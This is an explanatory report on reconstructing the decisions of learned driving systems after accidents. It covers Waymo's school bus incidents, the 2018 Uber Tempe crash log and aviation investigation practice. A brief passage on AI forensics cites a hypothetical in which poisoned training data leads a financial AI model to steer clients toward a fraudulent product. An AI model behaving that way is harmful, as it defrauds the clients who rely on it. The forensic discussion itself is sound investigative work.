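# Reconstructing the decisions of learned control and perception systems after an accident

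## What investigators need to explain

Accident reconstruction uses physical traces, recordings and testimony to establish how an accident happened. Investigators now have to apply it to learned systems, which are perception or control systems whose behaviour comes at least partly from parameters fitted to data, not only from handwritten rules. Parameters are numbers inside the system, often millions or billions of them, that a training procedure adjusts until the system produces the right outputs on examples. After an injury or outage involving such a system, investigators can't look up the rule behind a learned behaviour because nobody wrote one.

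An incident involving a school bus in Austin, Texas, makes a good first case because nobody was hurt and the sequence of events is short. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, approached a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car was running on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. It stopped and sent a query to a human remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus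 while the stop arms were still out.

A human agent gave the wrong answer, so an inquiry confined to the neural network would miss that error. Investigators also need to explain why the car needed to send a query when it had already stopped, and why a one-word answer from the agent in Michigan was enough to set it moving. When the NTSB published its account in March 2026, it had not yet determined the probable cause, the formal statement of cause and contributing factors that concludes its investigations.

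Waymo had already changed its software to address how its cars behaved around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then moved off too early. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Waymo said that the fix had reached every affected car by mid-November 2025, and most of the violations happened after that. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Investigators need an explanation as well as a patch because several different faults can produce the same visible violation, and an update that removes one may leave the others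 in place.

### From sensor to brake

How much an investigator can read off a log depends on how the developer built the system. For two decades the usual design was a modular pipeline, a chain of separate programs that each do one job and hand the result on. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the chain for cars, and it runs roughly like this:

1. **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) deliver raw measurements. A localisation step works out where the car is on its map.
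2. **Detection and classification.** The software picks objects out of the measurements and gives each a label, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist".
3. **Tracking.** It links successive sightings of the same object. The stored past positions are the object's tracking history, which the software uses to estimate speed and predict a path.
4. **Prediction.** It extends each object's path a few seconds into the future.
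5. **Planning.** It chooses a path and speed for the car itself.
6. **Actuation.** It turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The last two steps make up the controller, the part of an automated system that turns its estimate of the situation into commands.

Investigators need to know what each step passed to the next. Suppose a car hits someone crossing a dark road. If the log holds a pedestrian with the correct position and speed, but the plan was to drive on, the fault lies in planning. If it holds a stationary object labelled "unknown", the planner may have worked as intended with bad information. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names this ability to pinpoint the malfunctioning module as the main advantage of the modular design. The ability is limited because, as Nebot and Berrio Perez point out, the modules may themselves use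 machine learning. The log then records that a classifier chose the label "unknown", and when, but not why.

An end-to-end network does the whole job with one trained function. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving*, write the idea down as a mapping

C : E → A

where E is the set of all environments in which the vehicle may operate, A is the set of actions it can take, and C assigns an action to every environment. The definition leaves out everything between E and A, and so, very nearly, does the design. Engineers train the entire network at once, so that the correction for a bad steering output runs all the way back to the layers that receive the camera images. The network forms whatever intermediate quantities help it drive. Engineers can record those quantities, but they are long lists of numbers, and there need not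 be any one number that means "pedestrian". Tesla went this way in 2024, when, by Nebot and Berrio Perez's account, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network.

Few systems on the road purely follow either design. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts the loss of interpretability as a significant drawback of end-to-end systems because it hampers debugging and verification, and describes intermediate designs that try to recover some of it. Waymo uses one such design, which it describes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its model is trained end to end but also outputs objects, their attributes and road elements in readable form, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, in the newsletter Understanding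 AI, argues that people greatly exaggerate the contrast between the two companies. Waymo stresses the difference, and its vice president of onboard software told Axios that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). That may well be right, but Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so.

The mixed design is better for an investigator than a bare network, but it can still mislead. Waymo's components pass each other learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers people can't read, as well as readable objects. The object list in a log could therefore be correct while the error passed through the embeddings. Researchers are working on ways to read them. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) breaks a network's internal state into concepts people can understand and estimates how much each influenced the choice of trajectory.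 The paper also acknowledges that the field still lacks general methods for describing how end-to-end models behave and fail.

### Four questions

Whatever the design, a full reconstruction has to answer four questions:

1. What did the system sense?
2. What did it compute and command?
3. Why did those inputs produce that output?
4. Why did people build, train and deploy the system in a way that let this happen?

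To learn what the system sensed, investigators need the raw sensor recordings, with reliable timestamps and some evidence that the sensors were working. They also want a view of the scene from outside the vehicle, because the vehicle's own data cannot show what its sensors missed. In Austin, the bus carried cameras that film passing traffic. In Santa Monica, California, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the NTSB had footage from both the car and a school surveillance camera.

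Answering the second question requires logs of the intermediate values, the commands, the software version, any messages to and from remote staff, and who or what was in control. The record of control can change investigators' understanding of an accident. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026). The software was engaged, but according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car indicated that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was traveling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. Such a log can show whose command the car followed, but not why the driver pressed the pedal.

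To explain why the inputs led to the output, investigators need more than a log. They need the exact model that was running, preferably as a checkpoint (a saved copy of its parameters and internal state at a known time), the surrounding software, and a way to rerun both with something changed. For example, four other vehicles had already passed the Austin bus when the remote agent replied. Investigators can only guess whether the movement of those vehicles affected what the car computed unless they rerun the system without them.

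The fourth question is about people and organisations, and its evidence is mostly documents and interviews: design requirements, training data, test results, staffing, approvals. The Santa Monica collision shows why investigators cannot wait to ask it until the other three questions have turned up a malfunction. The car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, and it braked. The child had come out quickly from between queued vehicles. Every component may have worked as its engineers intended. NHTSA is nevertheless asking whether the car exercised appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, and how Waymo intended it to behave in school zones. Its inquiry also covers posted limits, and the collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance that a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. After a test vehicle struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018,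 the NTSB likewise examined the company's safety culture and government testing policy as well as the software, according to its list of *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

The evidence gets harder to obtain further down the list. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigators by their access to the system. White-box investigators have the model's parameters and training data, grey-box investigators have the deployed system's logs and configuration, and black-box investigators see only inputs and outputs. In their hypothetical example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can reconstruct the sequence of events with medium confidence. An outside regulator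 can show that the behaviour was systematic, but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. On the road, a company that builds and operates its own cars has white-box access to them, while an injured pedestrian starts with almost nothing. The NTSB's access falls somewhere in between, and it has made Waymo a party to both of its current investigations.

### Why ordinary software forensics falls short

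Digital forensics is a mature field with published standards, and much of it applies to learned systems. Investigators still copy storage devices, verify the copies and align timestamps. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept this, but object that the established process models do not describe in any detail the new kinds of evidence, such as parameters, checkpoints and training data. *FALC* (2026), a proposed inventory of the traces that AI systems leave behind, reports that investigators often do not know which traces to look for, and that no established method exists for analysing many of the traces they do find.

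The deeper difficulty is that parameters come with no stated reasons. In a conventional program, an investigator can find the line that triggered the action, read the condition, see who wrote it and when, and often find the requirement it was meant to satisfy. A single weight in a network has its value because, together with all the others, that value reduced an error score during training. Nobody wrote it, and it has no purpose of its own. There may also be no bug to find. Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask investigators to keep open the possibility that the model functioned correctly and still produced a harmful output.

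The reasons for a learned system's behaviour, if there are any, lie in its training, much of which may no longer be available to investigators by the time of the accident. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two common phases in training driving networks. Engineers first train the network to imitate recorded human driving, then refine it on rare and often synthetic situations by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens desirable behaviour. A car that creeps forward might therefore have learned to do so from human drivers, from a reward for not holding up traffic, or from a quirk of the simulator. Waymo trains large "teacher" models and distils them into the smaller "student" models that run in its cars, so part of the explanation may lie in a model that never ran in the car. Training-data attribution methods, which estimate how much particular training examples changed a model's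 output, can help, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun would treat the results as indicators rather than proof, since in large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

Investigators also cannot count on reproducing the behaviour by replaying the recorded inputs, because the output can depend on other things, such as random seeds, settings and software version. A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that the log is wrong, and one successful replay supports a theory less than it would with ordinary code.

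### Safety, liability and punishment

What counts as a finished answer in an accident investigation depends on the investigation's purpose. Atakishiyev and colleagues don't separate finding the cause from assigning blame. In their case study, two cars, one of them autonomous, collide while turning left at a junction, and the investigators' main question is who caused the accident. A stored history of the autonomous car's explanations for its actions is meant to help them find the main cause and decide whom to blame. Knowing which car made the wrong move might well be enough for an insurer, but an engineer still has to explain why it made that move. The stored explanation is itself an output of the system, so somebody has to check it against the rest of the evidence.

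In the US, the NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2021) describes the agency's investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties. Their purpose is to determine one or more probable causes and prevent similar accidents, not to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. The NTSB does not permit questions about legal liability at its hearings. Other agencies may run their own inquiries, but they take no part in deciding the probable cause. NHTSA, by contrast, looks for safety defects in vehicles and checks that the manufacturer's remedy works.

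Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* similarly provides for inspectors who try to determine what caused an incident, "but not to determine blame or liability". It makes it an offence to disclose the information they gather, or to use it for another purpose, without authorisation. Inspectors may report a finding from which a reader could infer blame, as long as they express no opinion on blame themselves. This seems hard to avoid, since a useful account of why a car ran into someone will usually mention a decision that somebody made. The law firm Shoosmiths describes the new investigation function as a proposal on which the government was still seeking views.

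Civil courts can decide a case with much less explanation. The European Union has revised its product liability law partly because, according to the Council of the EU, injured people have had trouble gathering evidence as products have become more complex. Under the new rules, according to an analysis published by Chambers, a legal directory, a court must presume that a product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely. A manufacturer could therefore have to pay compensation even if nobody has explained the network's behaviour. That may be fair to the injured person, but it doesn't help engineers decide what to change in the other cars.

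## The 2018 Tempe crash, reconstructed from its log

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had fitted with its own experimental ADS. The ADS had been driving for 19 minutes, and an operator sat behind the wheel to monitor it and take over in an emergency.

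The public record of what the software did consists of the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual account of the driving system. Uber's software was a modular pipeline, so investigators could see what each step had produced.

### The evidence and who supplied it

Almost all the evidence about the software came from Uber. The company gave the NTSB data covering the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads. The data showed when the system detected Herzberg, how it labelled her, what paths it predicted for her, and what the system planned and did in response. Uber also supplied a playback of the sensor and vehicle-motion data at the investigators' request, and the investigators built their timeline from the sensor output. The three members of the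 group behind the NTSB's automation report were an NTSB investigator, ATG's chief of staff and a senior technical adviser from Volvo.

Investigators could check part of this against Volvo's control modules, which had stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. The NTSB found that Volvo's vehicle-motion data was consistent with Uber's. But Volvo's modules held nothing about what Uber's software had perceived, and the module that records interventions by the car's factory-fitted safety systems was empty because those systems were off whenever Uber's was driving. The labels in the timeline therefore rest on Uber's data alone. The NTSB's reports don't suggest that Uber altered the labels, which reflect poorly on the company, but if a company were less cooperative, investigators would want some way to verify them.

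The operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet operators used to communicate with the system. Uber's tablet data showed that she had not touched it for the previous 19 minutes. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, she said that neither of her phones was in use before the crash. Police then obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

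The forward-facing video shows less than the operator could have seen. Herzberg first appears in it about 2 seconds before impact, when her shoes become visible. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour in the following days found visibility considerably better than in the recording. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle, dressed similarly to Herzberg, from 637 feet away.

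### The last six seconds

The NTSB's timeline lists each change in how the system classified Herzberg or predicted her path. Each classification or prediction applies until a later row replaces it.

| Seconds before impact | Label (sensor) | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static |
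| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Fully in the car's path; steering around it no longer possible; system starts suppressing its braking |
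| 0.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Suppression ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

The system slowed the car from about 45 mph to 39 mph over the last four seconds for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan it had generated 3.6 seconds before impact. From the speed data alone, this could easily be mistaken for braking for a pedestrian. A slight communication delay makes it unclear whether the emergency slowdown also began before the operator took the wheel.

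Some of these details changed during the investigation. In its *Preliminary Report*, the NTSB put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. It gave the order of the labels as unknown object, vehicle, bicycle, which matches the lidar's sequence if one leaves out the radar's first label. It also wrongly described the system as not designed to alert the operator. The final timeline includes an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, though this was too late to be of practical use.

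### How the software failed to predict her path

Herzberg was crossing the road almost at right angles to the traffic. The system detected her more than five seconds before impact and continued tracking her until the crash, yet until the last 1.2 seconds it never predicted that she would move into the car's lane. The NTSB's automation report sets out the rules that produced this result:

1. The software gave each detected object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".
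2. It then assigned a goal that depended on the label and location. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and neither did a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.
3. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history to predict several possible paths, and updated them as the object moved.
4. If the label changed, it stopped using the earlier tracking history and treated the object as new.

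When the lidar first registered Herzberg, the software labeled her "other", a class to which it assigned no goal, and it had no history from which to work out her speed. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was. She was still in the left-turn lanes, and the software disregarded static "other" objects unless they were directly in the car's path. A second later the label changed to "vehicle", and the software again had no history to use. After another 0.3 seconds with that label, it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car, as a vehicle there normally would.

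Over the next second the label switched back and forth several times, and each switch reset the prediction to static. A car that stays in its own lane will not hit an object standing in the next lane or driving along it, so neither prediction required the planner to slow the car.

*What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of who was responsible for what in the crash, attributes the failed prediction to the loss of path information at each change of label. That explanation is correct, but the timeline suggests it is incomplete. The software labeled the object a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. It therefore had about a second of unbroken history showing the object moving sideways across the road, yet it still predicted that the object would travel along the lane. The goal that came with the label seems to have outweighed the observed movement. This is an inference, because the NTSB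 notes that path prediction also relied on many factors not listed in its table.

Even if the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because its design did not account for jaywalking. But it could have predicted her crossing from her observed velocity, without a lane-following goal distorting the prediction. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to allow it to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

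### Why the car did not brake hard

At 1.2 seconds before impact the system detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where preventing a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², about 0.71 g, or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so the second limit governed how abruptly the car could brake. Police determined that the car could brake harder than 0.71 g, averaging 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

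In an emergency, the software first held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression." This gave the system time to verify the hazard and calculate another path, and gave the operator time to take over, although the software did not alert her when the delay began. If the operator did not act and the danger remained, the software would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as its limits allowed just to make the impact less severe.

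Together, these rules left little chance of hard braking. By definition, the permitted braking could not prevent a collision in an emergency. After waiting a second and getting closer, the car could brake hard only if the hazard had eased, for example because the person had moved out of the way. In Tempe, the car could not have braked in time even with the jerk limit as the only restriction, because deceleration rising at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² and only 1.2 seconds remained.

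Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable in an experimental system. It objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake to reduce the severity of a crash, when so few other safeguards remained.

Uber had removed one safeguard, Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and, according to Volvo's simulations, might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber and Volvo regarded it as incompatible with Uber's self-driving system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between their commands if both systems issued them. The companies solved both problems after the crash.

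Accounts of the crash often conflate these decisions. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that Uber had disabled its driving system's emergency braking. Uber had disabled Volvo's system but only restricted its own. According to an early account in Fortune (2018), Uber executives had told the news site The Information that the system was too inclined to dismiss objects in its path. Fear of false alarms did influence the one-second pause, but the log shows no point at which the software dismissed Herzberg as a false detection.

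### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It named five contributing factors:

- ATG's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.
- ATG's oversight of its operators was ineffective.
- ATG lacked adequate mechanisms for addressing automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying close attention to a system that rarely fails.
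- Herzberg, who was impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- The Arizona Department of Transportation's oversight of automated vehicle testing was insufficient.

In its statement, the NTSB attributed all three of ATG's failings to its inadequate safety culture and did not mention the classifier, the path prediction or the braking rules. Those appear in the separate findings, where the NTSB criticises ATG for failing to manage the risk from its system's known kinds of limitation, including the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The NTSB expected an experimental system to make such errors and was mainly concerned with what ATG had put in place to stop them from killing someone.

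ATG's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. ATG trained operators for such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies, but its software assigned no goal to a pedestrian crossing midblock. In autumn 2017, ATG cut the number of people in each car from two to one. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, ATG had a technical system safety team, but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan.

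ATG also had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its cell phone policy and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe operator. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and on the first loop that evening she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the section of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

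The human-factors site Visual Expert objects to this weighting because the NTSB left the driving system's own faults out of the contributing factors. That is a fair criticism of the formal statement, which is the part most people will read, although the report itself documents the faults at length. SiliconANGLE (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the actions of both the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", namely Uber's safety culture. Remarks like this may explain why *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* gives safety culture as the most likely cause, while the official statement names the operator's failure.

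The NTSB made six recommendations, which it sent out in letters dated 11 December 2019:

- NHTSA should require companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary.
- NHTSA should set up a process for evaluating those assessments, including whether companies monitor operators' attention adequately.
- Arizona should require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators.
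- Arizona should have a group of experts evaluate each application before it grants a permit.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should inform the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures.
- ATG should finish introducing a safety management system.

None of the six concerns the classifier, its training or the data that a test car should record. Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that in August 2020 Uber promised to publish more safety information in an update to its voluntary self-assessment.

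### Why the labels changed

The rules explain what the software did after each change of label, but not why it labelled the same person "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" within three seconds, and never "pedestrian". Neither the NTSB's automation report nor the final report's account of the driving system explains this or describes the data on which Uber trained the classifier. The final report mentions machine learning in general terms, as part of how companies develop such systems.

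One sentence in the NTSB's final report comes closest to an explanation. It attributes the failures to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian and to predict her path to the absence of a crosswalk and a design that did not consider jaywalkers. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes this to mean that the model used crosswalks as a feature for recognising pedestrians. That is possible, but other passages are evidence against it. The NTSB describes how the software predicted paths for people away from crosswalks whom it continually classified as pedestrians, so it must have been able to apply the label there. The analysis likewise states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The absence of a crosswalk is therefore a much better explanation for the missing goal than for the wrong label.

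*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on the trade-off between speed and accuracy in automated vehicles, cites conflicting information from different sensors as the cause. The timeline gives this little support, since it lists radar as the source of the first label and lidar as the source of every later one. However, the system combined radar, lidar and camera data using rules that gave priority to some tracking methods and to more recent observations, so a conflict could have arisen there without appearing in the published table.

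Distance may explain the lidar's first label. The car was about 350 feet from Herzberg when the radar detected her, and the lidar's stated range was just over 328 feet, so she was probably near the limit of that range when the lidar registered an unknown object 0.4 seconds later. But the label was still switching between "vehicle" and "other" when the car was roughly 165 to 235 feet from the point of impact. Perhaps the training data contained too few people walking beside bicycles, or the classifier's scores for two labels were so close that small changes in the lidar returns changed which label it chose.

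To decide between these explanations, investigators would need the classifier's score for each label at each moment, its training examples, and reruns on altered data, such as data with the bicycle removed. The NTSB identified the exact software version, 2018.071.3p1, but neither report describes such a test. Uber ran a simulation with newer software and reported that it classified Herzberg correctly, but that version contained many changes, so investigators cannot tell from the result what was wrong with the old classifier.

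*Inside Uber ATG's Data Mining Operation* describes Uber's measurements of how real pedestrians cross roads, which were meant to improve its machine-learned perception and prediction models. The article is not about the software in the Tempe car and does not explain why its classifier failed. The NTSB could make its recommendations without knowing why, because it argued that Uber should have been ready for such failures whatever their cause. Engineers at another company, however, can copy Uber's change to the tracking history but cannot tell from the reports which examples their own training data might be missing.

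## Aviation accident investigation as a model

In Tempe, the NTSB had to get nearly all its evidence about the software from the company that wrote it. In aviation, the law requires airliners to carry recorders, and crash investigators work under international rules that date back to 1951. People who want better investigations of learned systems often point to the aviation system as a model.

### International rules for investigations

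The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets the rules for investigating aviation accidents. Under ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Each state must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. Investigators must have unrestricted access to the evidence without delay. Courts may hold their own proceedings, but these must be separate from the investigation.

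The country where an accident happens normally investigates it. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each appoint a representative. Representatives may bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer, examine the wreckage, attend tests and recorder read-outs, and join the discussions about causes. In return, they must hand over all relevant information they have and keep the investigation's progress confidential.

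Annex 13 also protects certain records, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and medical details. The investigating state may not release them for purposes other than accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. The rule exists because people might stop talking openly to investigators if their words could end up in court. The state must still publish its final report, within twelve months if possible. If the report takes longer, the state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

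States don't always manage this. In March 2026 ICAO amended the annex because some investigations had ended early or passed to other organisations, so their final reports were late or never appeared. New guidance suggests that a state with a conflict of interest could delegate the investigation to another state or invite outside observers. The amendment applies from November 2028.

Since 26 November 2026, the annex has also covered certificated remotely piloted aircraft. Investigators can now examine the remote pilot's station and the data link as well as the aircraft. An equivalent rule for driverless cars would cover the remote assistance centre in Michigan whose agent gave the Waymo car in Austin a wrong answer.

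### Flight recorders

An airliner has a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, both in casings built to survive a crash and a fire. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the control surfaces.

*Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, a US rule in the online federal code (eCFR), requires digital recording and a ready way to retrieve the data. Airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record 88 parameters. A companion rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, requires the recorder to run continuously from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll. Operators must keep the data until the aircraft has flown at least 25 hours.

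Cockpit voice recorders held 30 minutes of audio when they became mandatory in 1966, and later models held two hours. Under the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), airliners built since 16 May 2025 must have recorders that hold 25 hours. Existing airliners have until 16 May 2030 to comply, according to the FAA's August 2026 notice to operators, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*.

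The case for the longer recording came largely from near misses. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew cleared to land on a runway in San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead. They descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials realised how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation. A crash usually cuts power to the recorder and stops it, but after a near miss the aircraft often keeps flying and new audio replaces the old. The NTSB recommended 25-hour recordings in October 2018, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more investigations hampered by overwritten recordings. The FAA took more than seven years to issue its rule, although a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. If a recording rule for learned systems took as long to revise, it would lag far behind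 the systems it covers.

### Manufacturers inside the investigation

Investigators usually need the manufacturer's help to interpret data from the recorders. In the US, they get this help through the party system. The NTSB invites organisations to join an investigation if their staff, products or activities were involved and they can supply technical experts. In an airliner crash, these typically include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by right. The experts work in subject groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. Parties help to establish the facts and may propose findings, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board members determine the probable cause.

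An agency with a few hundred staff can't employ an expert on every flight computer, so without the parties it would often have data that nobody there fully understood. The drawback is that companies help to investigate themselves. Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warned in *Safety in the Skies* (2000) that the companies best placed to help are also likely to be defendants in lawsuits over the same accident. The NTSB can discipline a party, but only to a limited extent. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about the panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737, because Boeing had discussed the case with journalists. It kept Boeing as a party, presumably because it still needed the company's help.

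Aviation limits investigators' dependence on the parties in two ways. Investigators can read the recorders in their own laboratories, and the parties have conflicting interests. An airline and a pilots' union both have reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the pilots. A robotaxi company, by contrast, may design the software, own the cars, run the service and supervise the remote staff, roles that are divided among several parties in aviation. The Tempe group at least included a Volvo adviser as well as Uber's representative.

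### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it abruptly pitched nose down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. It pitched down again, less severely, just under three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated with help from its French and US counterparts, Airbus, the airline and Northrop Grumman, which made the unit that had failed. The ATSB published its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), just over three years after the accident.

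The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight computers with values such as airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Too high an angle causes a stall, so the computers push the nose down if they calculate that the angle is dangerously high.

**What the recorders showed.** Two minutes before the first dive, the first unit began sending spikes (brief, wildly wrong values) among correct ones. One second before the dive, the data recorder logged an angle of 50.625° from that unit, when the true angle was about 2°. The autopilot was off, neither pilot had pushed the nose down, and the acceleration data showed no turbulence.

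The record had large gaps. The unit sent the angle of attack 16 times a second, but the recorder stored it only once a second. The recorder also did not store the flight computers' pitch commands, which investigators needed to explain, so they had to infer the commands from the movement of the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch.

Investigators also had data from a quick access recorder, which airlines fit for routine monitoring and which no regulation required on this aircraft. The mandatory recorder switched to another unit whenever the first unit flagged a value as invalid, while the quick access recorder mostly stayed with the first unit. Investigators compared the two recordings and found that the first unit had flagged most of its faulty attitude data as invalid but had sent its faulty air data, including the angle of attack, as valid. The quick access recorder couldn't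 represent angles above 45° and stored a spike of 50.625° as 5.801°, so anyone relying on it alone would have badly underestimated the spikes.

**How the spikes caused a dive.** The flight computers had a defence against bad readings, and it failed in one situation:

1. Normally, the computers averaged the angles from the first two units, and used the third to check that all three agreed.
2. If the first or second unit deviated significantly from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
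3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next readings without checking them in the same way.
4. A second spike present at that moment therefore went straight into the average: (50.6° + 2.3°) / 2 ≈ 26°.
5. Two protective functions responded to the false angle, one commanding 4° of nose-down elevator and the other 6°.

For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's attempt to pull the nose up had no effect.

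Airbus tested this explanation in an engineering simulator from the aircraft's development. The recorded elevator movements were enough to account for the dive, but the pilots' recorded inputs were not enough to account for those movements. Airbus then simulated two spikes and varied how long the second lasted beyond the 1.2 seconds. At about 400 milliseconds, the simulated elevator movements matched the recorded ones. The spike must also have lasted less than a second, because the computers would otherwise have rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.

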